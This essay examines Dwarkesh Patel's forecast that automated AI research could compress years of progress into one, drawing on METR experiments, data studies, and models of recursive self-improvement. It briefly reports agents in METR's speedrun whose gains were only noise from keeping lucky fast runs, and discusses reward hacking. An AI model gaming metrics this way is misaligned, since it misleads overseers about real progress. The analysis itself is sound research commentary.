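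Patel already half expected to be wrong. He told Sanderson that people keep finding deep reasons why AI can't do something shortly before it does it, and that developers would probably find a way to train these abilities too, though not with current methods. He had also suggested to Tao that progress might come fastest in fields where ideas can be checked quickly, even if those ideas are harder. He noted that Newton published his theory of gravity almost two centuries before Darwin published the simpler idea of natural selection, perhaps because Newton could test his equations against the Moon's orbit.

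By November, Patel still believed most of the same things about what AI could and couldn't do, but he had changed his mind about whether that mattered for AI research.

### Ord's objection

*Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published on 23 August by the philosopher Toby Ord, gave a fuller account of what AI still lacked. Patel had cited Ord's estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning in 2025. Ord argued that automating proof would be one more stage in a long process of automation. Great mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, and computers took that over without ending the subject.

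The next skill, in his view, is asking the right question. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that settled them one by one, taking a microsecond each, would not reach the unit-distance problem before the stars burned out. Mathematicians somehow go almost straight to the important questions, and Ord saw very little evidence that AI could do this. Nobody has a good test of the skill, so it can't be trained with an automatic reward.

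He gives a rough measure of how much a question contributes to a theorem. If a theorem takes *n* bits of information to state, the yes-or-no question behind it already contains *n* − 1 of them, and the answer adds only the last one. This neatly shows that choosing a question narrows the possibilities enormously, but it's a poor measure of difficulty, because it counts the answer to the Riemann hypothesis as one bit, the same as the result of a coin toss.

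Ord values new fields most. Before the seventeenth century, nobody could state a question about expected values or variance, because probability theory didn't exist. He thinks Euclid could have understood the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry after an afternoon of drawings in the sand, yet nobody had them for another two thousand years. It isn't obvious that more computation would have helped. But Ord allows that AI may acquire these abilities "very swiftly".

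Patel quotes Ord and accepts the point, but uses it to support his own argument. He replies that AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem even though it could neither "ask powerful questions" nor open up new areas of mathematics.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI must master those skills before it can do important research. It doesn't address Ord's own claim, which was about what would be left for mathematicians to do after machines had taken over proof. It also overlooks that AI could do without the ability to ask good questions because people had already asked them. The Clay Institute had stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely, in four versions, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found an unusual way to attack it. Patel's argument therefore also depends on the important questions in AI research being easy to state.

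### Understanding and results

Patel thinks working through thousands of small questions would be worth far more in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians and AI companies want different things. Mathematicians want understanding, and they care about most conjectures mainly because trying to prove them might produce a new theory. Patel writes that inventing group theory or the Cartesian grid mattered far more than knowing how many pairs of dots can be one unit apart. An AI company wants a training method that produces a better model, and doesn't much mind if nobody can explain why it works. He says deep learning has needed little new theory over the past decade and a half.

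Mathematicians often talk this way about their own work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis says the real innovation in his most original paper was the language that made its main theorem possible, especially two definitions. The paper never appeared in a journal, but other researchers took up the language in a 700-page book.

The Riemann proof shows the contrast better than anything in Patel's essay. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, but after more than 250,000 pages gave up on what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true but have learned little about why. If Claude had found an equally baffling way to train models at half the cost, Anthropic could have started using it the same week.

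People also usually need to understand new mathematics before they can use it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of things with them. An AI company can use a method without understanding it if it can measure whether the method works. That depends on whether AI research has scores as reliable as a proof checker.

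Patel's contrast works best for improvements to methods that companies already use. His example of a larger advance is the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, the Anthropic researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers already knew about attention, its central component. If so, a system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner. But Douglas already knows the answer, and Patel had said earlier, about reasoning models, that inventions look simpler in hindsight.

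Tao's example from the history of AI is more awkward for Patel. Tao told him that deep learning was a niche for a long time, and that getting answers purely by training on data was controversial for years before it produced results. A company that kept only what measurably worked might well have dropped it, much as an astronomer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected Copernicus's model. If continual learning needs another such idea, one that looks worse than existing methods until someone has developed it for years, the speed of AI's progress in mathematics is a poor guide to when an automated researcher would find it.

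## Whether progress in AI research can be measured automatically

Mathematicians can use a program to check whether a proof is correct, but AI companies have no program that can check whether a new training method has made a model more intelligent in general. They have to measure something narrower and hope that it improves along with general intelligence. Patel's comparison with mathematics depends on how often it does. In his November reply, he names four of these narrower measures, or verifiable proxies, and thinks people could come up with many more.

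### Four proxies

Researchers already use prediction loss all the time. For each token of held-out text, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token based on the text before it. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1/4 gives 1.39. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text and try to lower it. Patel considers it more than a proxy, because pretraining consists of lowering this number.

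With a small model, the whole experiment is quick and inexpensive. It is also hard to game, provided none of the held-out text has leaked into the training data. In a July note on measuring agents' research ability, METR (2026) points out that researchers may not know how well a pretraining method works on a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on computing. They therefore test ideas on small models first, and some of those results don't hold for larger ones.

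Patel also suggests measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. A program can run the game and read the score, and the developer could count the hours of play the AI needs to reach a human standard. People learn new games much faster than current models do, so the test measures an ability that the models lack.

A developer could fairly easily inflate the score, though, by training the model on hundreds of similar games until a new one was hardly new. The score would then rise without the model becoming a better learner. Patel (2026) made much the same complaint in *The sample efficiency black hole*, five months before his essay. He doubted that models had come to need much less data to learn a subject, and thought developers had mostly given them wider and better data. Success at games may also be weak evidence of ability at other work. In the notes to Patel (2026),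 *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil expects AIs that can beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, by next year, yet his median for full automation is 2040. A careless version of the test could also confuse mastering a game quickly with beating it after a lot of practice, which is easier.

The third proxy is how fast an AI trained only on text from 1700 or earlier can work out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The training text would include Newton's *Principia* but not the curved geometry or the theory of electromagnetism that Einstein built on. Success would be strong evidence of original thought and hard to fake, though a modern editor's footnote in the old texts could accidentally reveal later physics. But the test is a very poor guide for daily research. Existing models have all been trained on text about Einstein, so every test of a new method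 would need a model trained from scratch, and there isn't much text from before 1700. Nearly every method would also score zero, so researchers couldn't tell which of two failed methods came closer.

The last proxy is the number of open mathematical problems an AI can solve. A proof checker makes cheating difficult, unless the problem was mistranslated into formal language. But this score can rise enormously while other abilities barely improve. GPT-6, for example, has produced famous proofs but edits video poorly.

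An automated researcher has to compare thousands of small changes, so it needs a score that takes little compute and improves gradually. Prediction loss fits best but is the narrowest of the four measures. The games and the relativity test come closer to what Patel means by general intelligence, but they would work better if used only occasionally.

### Practising on small models

A company can use automatic scores to train an AI to do research, as well as to judge what the AI discovers. Ryan Greenblatt described how this might work in an August debate on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*). The AI would get eight advanced chips and a task such as training a GPT-2-sized model to a given loss as quickly as possible, and reinforcement learning would reward whatever worked. Companies could create many such tasks, with image classifiers or video generators in place of language models, and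 Greenblatt presumes they have already started.

He thinks AI research is in some ways better suited to this training than mathematics. A mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is nearly finished, but someone trying to halve a model's training time can see when they are halfway there. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up without interfering with each other, so an AI can keep each one that works and look for the next. Greenblatt expected the transfer of skills from small tasks to real research to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

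Patel was still sceptical, and gave the example of scaling laws, the formulas that predict how loss falls as models, data and computing power grow. Their value could eventually be measured, because they helped companies train better models. But someone first had to think of looking for them and work out which experiments would reveal them, and that takes much longer than lowering one small model's loss. Greenblatt replied that anyone can explain scaling laws in a few minutes, unlike the deepest ideas in mathematics. In his view, AIs mainly lack a good researcher's feel for which experiments will work.

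The best public test of this kind of research is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. By March 2026 the record was under 86 seconds. Contestants invented an optimiser (the rule that decides how each training step changes the weights) called Muon for it, and developers have since adopted it widely. So at least one advance found by improving a single number that takes little compute to measure was useful at much larger scales, as Patel's argument requires.

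METR had agents try to beat the record and compared the cost of their improvements with the cost of human ones. It estimated from interviews with two prolific contestants that cutting the time by 1% takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500. It then spent more than $10,000 on six long agent runs to find the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than the agent. The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. By METR's estimate, $3,000 of human work would cut the record by about 1.2%, or one second.

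GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, the oldest models METR mentions, made no progress. Their scores appeared to improve because training times vary a little from run to run and the agents had kept the runs that happened to be fast. The gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, although METR judged that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes.

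These results support Patel's forecast less than the recent history of mathematics does, but they are easy to overinterpret. The human cost is a rough estimate, and METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR tested agents working alone, so a person with an agent might do much better. The models also predate GPT-6. GPT-5's apparent gains were only noise, while GPT-5.5 found real improvements, which suggests that newer models would probably do better again.

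METR had chosen a contest with a clear score and fairly quick checks, and it warned that this could make agents look more useful than they are. Much of AI research doesn't consist of improving an existing score, and neither did the test-design task that public models later failed completely at METR. Greenblatt said in August that AIs could already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that mediocre researchers aren't much help.

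### Inventing the transformer two years early

Sholto Douglas claims that people could have invented the transformer two years sooner, which can be tested against the history of its parts. Patel points out in the essay that researchers already saw attention as a way to run more of the training in parallel and pass information across longer stretches of text.

Before 2017, most language systems were recurrent networks, often LSTMs. They processed one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, so they couldn't process a long passage all at once and tended to lose information from its beginning. In 2014, researchers added attention to these networks for translation. Attention let the network draw on any word in the original sentence and set how much weight to give it.

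The inventors of the transformer removed the recurrent part and relied on attention to move information between words. That let chips process every word of a training passage at the same time. They also needed several other ingredients:

- a signal for each word's position, because attention by itself ignores word order
- small conventional networks that process each word separately between rounds of attention
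- residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks much easier to train
- layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range.

None of these was new in June 2017, but two were recent. Researchers published residual connections in December 2015 and layer normalisation in July 2016. A team working two years early, in mid-2015, would have needed substitutes for both. This was possible because rough versions existed, but it would have taken some inventing. By the summer of 2016 all the main parts were available, so a one-year head start looks quite realistic.

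Programs could also score a translation automatically by comparing it with human ones. The finished transformer scored higher than the best existing systems, so if an automated search had produced it, the score would have identified it as an improvement.

Finding the transformer would have been harder, because a partial version can be worse than a well-tuned recurrent network. For example, if a researcher removes the recurrence without adding a position signal, the model can't tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". A search that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements might reject that change and never reach the full transformer. Trying combinations blindly takes many experiments. There are more than two million ways to choose five techniques from 50, and researchers have to tune the settings for each combination before the comparison is fair.

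The transformer's advantage over LSTMs also grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 review of where efficiency gains have come from. Small experiments would therefore have understated its value. They were also a poor guide to model size, according to the review. Until 2022, companies trained models that were too large for the amount of data they used. The mistake didn't matter much until training runs became huge, and finding it required a series of expensive runs.

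In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert recalls the excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about "AutoML", the use of statistical methods to search for better architectures and settings. It never changed how he worked. Those programs had no information about the field, whereas a language model trained on the papers can predict which five of fifty techniques are likely to work well together, so it would need far fewer attempts.

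An AI with today's abilities and the literature of 2016 could plausibly have found the transformer within months. This supports Patel's claim about combining known ideas, but the AI would have started with attention, which someone else had to invent. The AI would also have needed good judgement about what to combine, and an automatic score would mainly have confirmed the result.

Patel had raised a similar problem with Greenblatt in August. He asked why, if breakthroughs depend on intelligence, the many researchers trying to make models reason in 2022 had taken so long to succeed. Greenblatt thought they could have got interesting results in mathematics even with GPT-3 if they had got many small details right. He thought they would have gone faster if they could have run every experiment without bugs as soon as they thought of it, and that extra computing power helped because it made up for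 their mistakes. If he is right, AI agents could save a lot of time even without original ideas.

### Cindy Wu's objection

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the difficult part, because "climbing a metric involves defining it". People want a model that is a good colleague or a sound scientist, and someone has to turn that vague idea into a number before an AI can improve it. If the number differs even slightly from what people want, the model will learn to exploit the difference. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, and AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Wu thinks designing good metrics, along with the data and practice tasks behind them, is most of the work of building AGI.

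Patel's first answer is that general advances show up on many different measures. Researchers can check whether a method that lowers prediction loss also helps with unfamiliar games and mathematics problems. He is right that cheating on all of these at once is harder than cheating on one, and the transformer's success far beyond translation fits his answer. But the tests in a collection can all miss the same ability. All four of Patel's proxies have definite answers and none involves dealing with people, so an AI could do very well on all four and still be a poor manager.

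When Patel asked Beren Millidge in September how 2036 might arrive without superintelligence, Millidge described a world where AI is extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark, but a persistent gap between practice tasks and the real world holds it back elsewhere. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some abilities beyond the tasks that models practise on. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s podcast with Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary on the August debate, also raises the safety concern that automated research would concentrate by default on what it can measure, which would make it more dangerous if the models doing the research had the wrong goals.

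The second half of Patel's answer is about data, which Max Farrens said in the reply was the part he didn't understand. Patel says that better data comes mostly from machine-learning researchers who aren't experts in any other subject. If so, an automated AI researcher could improve the data without hiring doctors or lawyers. His evidence is an experiment he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that used between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of computing.

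### What improved pretraining

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* uses one published recipe for building and training a model, and one public collection of training text, for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. The team trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text to see what happened when only one of them improved.

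They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and converted the scores into multipliers that measure the reduction in computation. If a new collection of text lets a model reach the old score with half the computation, the collection's multiplier is 2. At the largest size they tested, six years of better data produced a multiplier of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better recipes.

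Other estimates also give data a large role. Matching GPT-2, which cost roughly $43,000 to train in 2019, now costs about $73. The February review's guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in that drop, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering optimisations for 2.5 and better data for 8. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

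The exact ratio is much less certain than the general result. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from carefully chosen text, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre material. Many recipe improvements instead matter mainly at large scale, because they stop big training runs from failing or running out of memory. The team thinks making large runs workable was probably the main contribution of model research, and the experiment was too small to measure it.

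When the team measured the gains from better data and recipes together, efficiency improved by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The combined multiplier would be about 44 if the two gains were independent, as the team reports they mostly are. Part of the gain from better recipes apparently disappears when the data is better, or the benchmarks are too noisy to tell.

Patel overstates what the study covered and found. He tells Farrens that it covered data up to 2026 and that the main improvements were better filtering and better synthetic data (text written by AI). The published version ends in 2025, and the team says it did not investigate synthetic data. It also did not investigate material written by human experts. Most of the data collections were different selections from the same web crawl, so the study could not have shown that experts were important.

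It does support a narrower version of his answer. Filtering the web is work for machine-learning researchers, who can train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could do much of this by removing some of the data and measuring the effect. But the supply of web pages is limited, and so is the benefit of sorting them again. This kind of progress will stall if synthetic data turns out to be a poor substitute for new text, though the team has no particular reason to expect that.

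Wu was also talking about practice tasks, which matter most in reinforcement learning. The team acknowledges that much of the past two years' progress has come from reinforcement learning. An experiment on pretraining can't show whether AI researchers could do without the experts who help write those tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the wider problem and concludes that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration without stopping it.

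The experiment also offers some support for Wu. The team couldn't compare its models by their prediction loss on one fixed text, because the models had learned from different texts. Patel's favourite proxy therefore couldn't be used to measure the larger of the two sources of progress. The benchmarks had problems too. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, patents and legal opinions, scored much worse than models trained on the earlier pages linked from Reddit. The team suspects that much of the Pile doesn't help with multiple-choice questions about ordinary English text. An automated researcher trying to raise that score would have discarded the legal opinions, even though a company that wanted an AI lawyer would need them.

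### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Lambert thinks AI will keep improving AI, but that friction will keep the gains from compounding. He calls this lossy self-improvement. He mainly argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents will do well at improving one number, such as a model's loss, but the best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many numbers at once. A model with a lower loss may not be any more useful to users. He estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in reaching it without damaging the model's other abilities.

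He also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. Copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, and a person who can keep four agents busy may not be able to think of useful work for 400. Competition within companies for money and chips will slow progress further.

Lambert wrote that it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem, but OpenAI did almost exactly that with Navier–Stokes in September. That problem had a precise statement and a checkable answer, so his point may still hold for research that has neither. In *Where I stand on RSI*, published later that month, Lambert (2026) wrote that one of Patel's interviews had made him realise how much progress large numbers of agents could bring in the short term. He now accepts that designing and running experiments may soon be ten times faster, but he doesn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses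 or building intuition.

By October, Lambert agreed with much of Patel's case. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) describes many parts of AI research as very verifiable, including training speed and the cost of each answer. Lambert thinks AI could reasonably automate pretraining research within two or three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for the current class of models. That would be between late 2028 and late 2029, not much later than the slow end of Patel's range for an automated AI researcher. Lambert also says that many of the practice tasks companies buy are "cruddy" but clearly fixable, so he seems less worried about them than Wu is.

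Lambert still expects the result to be faster and cheaper versions of current models. He doubts that improving known measures will produce a new kind of AI, such as one capable of continual learning. Patel's forecast requires at least one advance of that size, because he says current models can't learn a job as people do. The transformer is an encouraging precedent if the necessary ideas are already in the literature and only need to be combined, but nobody knows whether they are. If AI has taken over most pretraining research by the end of 2028 and the models it produces still can't learn on the job, Lambert's account will look much better than Patel's.

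## From automated research to superintelligence within about a year

Nathan Lambert doubts that automated research will produce a new kind of AI that learns on the job. Patel's forecast depends on this happening within about a year, during which he expects as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. The AI systems doing the research would start with most of the weaknesses of today's models, so they would have to develop the missing learning abilities during the year.

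Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the general idea to the mathematician Irving John Good. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Patel starts instead with a system that equals people at AI research and is worse at most other things, so he has to explain how it gains the rest of its abilities.

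### His old objection

In December 2025 Patel didn't believe that an AI without basic learning abilities could invent them, and he expected AI to become superhuman by working throughout the economy. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) credits him with the phrase "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" for this route. Patel now expects the decisive improvement to happen inside an AI company, before AI has learned most jobs.

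Patel's argument from mathematics answers part of the old objection. If AI can solve a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions, it might also invent a better learning method without being a good learner itself. It would need a way to tell whether the new method works better than the old one, and his test of how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game is a reasonable candidate for this.

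The objection was also about how hard the problem is. Recent results in mathematics make decades of human failure much weaker evidence that a problem is hard. But the Navier–Stokes problem was precisely stated, whereas researchers don't agree on what would count as solving continual learning. Patel has good grounds for thinking a poor learner could do this research, but much weaker grounds for thinking the research would succeed within a year.

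Others who expect the same sequence also rely on research in general rather than a particular solution. In Patel's November conversation with Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, Kokotajlo predicted that limitations such as models' need for huge amounts of data would "melt away relatively quickly" once companies had fully automated AI research. That is plausible if research has become fast enough, so the pace of research during the compressed year matters a great deal.

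### Six years in one

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so about six years of progress has to fit into the compressed year. That is a sixfold speedup, compared with the roughly twofold speedup METR measured at Anthropic. The comparison is loose because METR's baseline is 2024 and 2025, while Patel's is the whole period since 2020.

A company could start the year below six times the old pace and still average six. If it started at twice the old pace and accelerated by a constant percentage each month, it would have to finish at about thirteen times the old pace.

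Software would have to improve even more than this suggests, because chips also contributed to progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Companies trained each new model on many more chips, and better ones, and they can't add six years' worth of chips in one year.

Suppose algorithms normally supply a fraction *s* of all progress and growing compute supplies the rest. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate while total progress runs at *p* times the old pace, algorithms must improve at this multiple of their usual rate:

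(*p* − (1 − *s*)) / *s*

Ajeya Cotra's estimates for Anthropic imply that *s* is between one-half and two-thirds. With *p* = 2, the formula reproduces her result that algorithms are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. With *p* = 6, they would improve 8.5 to 11 times as fast. Patel's one-year timeline therefore requires algorithms to improve three to four times as fast as they apparently do at Anthropic now.

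Cotra also assumed that the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of research labour. On that assumption, a company would need 70 to 120 times as much labour as it had before AI began to help, and more if ideas become harder to find. Human researchers couldn't supply that much labour, but a company with an automated AI researcher and enough chips could run many copies of it.

Patel said in 2025 that the compute used to train the most advanced models had grown more than fourfold a year. Fourfold growth is two doublings, so if algorithms contributed the same amount again, each year of progress was worth four doublings of compute, and six years were worth 24. If those six years were compressed into one, ordinary growth in compute would supply two of the 24 doublings. Software would have to supply the other 22, which means doing the same job with about four million times less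 computation.

That is more progress than in a well-known forecast that sounds bolder. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that automated research could probably fit a decade of human algorithmic progress into less than a year. He estimated that progress at a factor of 100,000 or more, or about 17 doublings. His decade covers only algorithms, whereas Patel's six years also include chips. These conversions are rough, but they show that "GPT-3 to GPT-6" describes a very large amount of progress.

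### A simple model of the feedback

Patel's one-year timeline is only possible if AI research speeds itself up. In the standard model used by economists and AI forecasters, better automated researchers speed up progress, while increasingly hard problems slow it down. The calculation below illustrates this model and is not Patel's.

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. A high *r* means ideas remain fairly easy to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research done each month.

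To double efficiency once more, the AI researchers must multiply the total research done so far by 2^(1/*r*), but they work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 2, this comes to about 0.71, so each doubling takes 29% less time than the last and progress accelerates until something outside the model stops it. Below the threshold of *r* = 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the acceleration fades. If *r* is 0.7, for example, the figure is about 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer.

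Patel's forecast requires more than an *r* above 1, because its 22 doublings have to fit into one year. On the assumptions above, software efficiency used to double every six months, and algorithms at Anthropic may now be improving three times as fast, in which case the first doubling would take two months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 22 doublings if the first takes two months |
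|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 7 months |
| 1.35 | 0.84 | 12 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years and 8 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | more than 300 years |

The last figure shows how little feedback helps when returns diminish quickly. It isn't a forecast, since companies would add a great many chips long before then. The starting speed matters too. If the arrival of a fully automated researcher cut the time for the first doubling to two weeks, an *r* of 1 would be enough to meet Patel's one-year timeline. With an *r* of 0.7, the same starting speed would give only seven or eight doublings in the year.

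Researchers commonly estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, as Davidson (2026) describes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Both rates are hard to measure from outside. Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, mentions rumours that efficiency improves tenfold a year. By contrast, Patel and Jerry Han studied pretraining and found a gain of 1.57 times a year in very small models.

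For illustration, suppose that research inputs grow by a factor of two and a half each year. The rumoured tenfold gain would then imply an *r* of about 2.5, comfortably enough for Patel's timeline of about a year. The gain in Patel's study would imply about 0.5, and the feedback would die out. That estimate is probably too low, because the study leaves out reinforcement learning and any improvements that help only large models. The tenfold figure is a rumour, and it may include some benefit from growing compute. Public evidence is consistent with either outcome, so Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements needed to estimate *r* properly.

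### The supply of good ideas

Returns could also diminish faster as research continues. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel that the feedback has to keep going "for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out" to produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. An *r* of 2 today would do little to support Patel's forecast if *r* fell below 1 after ten doublings.

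In 2025, Patel expected progress in algorithms to slow because researchers had already made the easy discoveries. He has since changed his mind, writing in the November essay that AI can still unlock "a ton of low-hanging fruit" in AI research.

Even if he is right about this, the result could be less than six years of progress. If researchers typically take about two years to find a good combination of known ideas, as Sholto Douglas thinks they did with the transformer, an AI that found all the combinations available today would bring forward roughly two years of progress. This gain would come only once, and the AI would then have to produce new ideas for others to build on, as the inventors of attention did for the transformer. New discoveries create new combinations, so the supply would partly refill, but nobody knows how quickly.

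### Experiments need chips and time

The simple model also assumes that automated researchers can use their extra speed without running more experiments. Machine learning is largely experimental, so an AI that has a thousand ideas a day still needs chips to test them.

Under the square-root assumption, labour and experiment compute are equally important, so if the number of chips is fixed, doubling AI labour raises research output by only about 41%. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. With an *r* of 2, which gave an explosion before, progress now continues at a steady pace. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes nearly twice as long as the last.

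This is probably too pessimistic, because better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If training a test model takes half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Much depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models or have to keep testing at the scale of the largest ones.

Labour and chips could also be harder to substitute for each other than the square-root formula implies. Davidson's earlier Forethought essay, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, discusses an economist's version of this objection. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the square-root formula. If the elasticity is below 1, even unlimited labour raises output only to a ceiling set by the supply of chips.

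If labour and chips start out equally important, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 means that infinitely many AI researchers could only double the pace of research. At 0.67 the ceiling is four times the starting pace, and at 0.8 it is sixteen times. Patel's one-year timeline requires algorithms to improve up to 11 times as fast as usual. An elasticity of 0.8 would allow that, but at 0.67 the company would also need many more chips for experiments. Whether the forecast is possible therefore depends on small differences in the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

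Davidson thinks cognitive labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields suggest. He concludes there is a good chance that compute won't slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. Better researchers can design more informative experiments and avoid pointless ones. But this gain is limited, because even researchers who make no mistakes will still need to run experiments.

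Tadepalli argues that chips already matter more than METR's report suggests. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no change in how much AI helps. A company also has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips as they become more productive. He therefore expects experiment compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does.

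Tadepalli also tests the largest claims about how much AI speeds up researchers by asking what a company would give up to keep it. If AI made every Anthropic researcher seven times faster, the same model implies that the company would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers or lose 91% of its experiment compute than lose its best AI models. He doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree to either trade.

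OpenAI asked its own researchers how much compute or headcount they would give up to use the latest AI instead of the older model GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. He thinks the real effect was larger, but not by much. The survey is rough evidence because people are not used to comparing the value of tools and colleagues, but it is a useful correction to staff reports of a twelvefold benefit.

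An automated researcher adds labour but not chips. If extra chips caused much of the present acceleration, adding labour alone will produce less in the compressed year than METR's doubling seems to imply. However, the survey covers assistants that still depend on human researchers. A system that could replace those researchers would remove delays that slow even a very good assistant.

AI companies can also get more chips. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Dylan Patel*, Patel 2026), Dylan Patel, the unrelated founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, put capital spending on AI at a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028. About a third of the compute coming into use in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic, and their share was growing. They were also moving chips from serving customers to research.

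So the number of chips available for research will not be fixed, and a company could increase it sharply by turning customers away. But moving chips to research is another gain that a company can make only once. If half of its chips already do research, moving the rest would double the total. By comparison, the compute used to train the best models would grow about 4,000-fold in six years at the rate Patel gave in 2025. In his November reply, he doesn't say how many chips the automated researchers would have during the compressed year.

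Training takes time, however many chips a company has. If a full-scale training run lasts three months, a company can fit only four into a year, one after another, and what researchers learn from one run can't improve those that have already started. AI researchers can do a lot with small models in the meantime, but they need a large run to find out which results hold at full scale. More efficient algorithms would also help, because they shorten the run needed to reach a given level of ability.

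### Algorithms that need scale

Some inventions are barely useful in small models but very useful in large ones. This makes it harder to use the past six years to predict what software could do with a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. In his example, the design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one four times as efficient. If researchers discover it when runs are small and measure its benefit after compute has grown a thousandfold, they will record a fourfold gain from software. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have gained only 10%. The estimate of *r* would then be too high, and an explosion would look more likely than it is.

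Davidson thinks the error is small in practice. Its size depends on how much compute grows between the discovery of an algorithm and the measurement of its benefit. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

He illustrates this with a company that trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. The company should instead test the new algorithms with its 2025 compute. The old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the resulting model, so the real gain is 2.5 times.

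Because the model uses a logarithmic scale, replacing 3.3 with 2.5 lowers *r* by about 24%. An *r* of 2.5 would fall to 1.9, still well above the threshold of 1, but an *r* of 1.2 would fall below it, to 0.91. Davidson's numbers are made up, so 24% is not an estimate of the real correction, but even a small error matters if the true value of *r* is near 1.

His answer also deals only with how to estimate *r*. Patel measures the compressed year's progress by the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and OpenAI's compute grew enormously between the two. Some methods behind GPT-6 would presumably have done little for a model the size of GPT-3. Automated researchers would have to find improvements that work at roughly the scale they already have, and nobody has had to make six years of progress that way. They would at least start with far more chips than OpenAI had in 2020, so methods that need scale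 would already work well for them.

### "Do you have a real job?"

In a comment under the essay, a reader named Jim, who writes as The 1690 Project, asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI all day. Jim, who had such a job, wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Many people who use AI at work would probably say the same.

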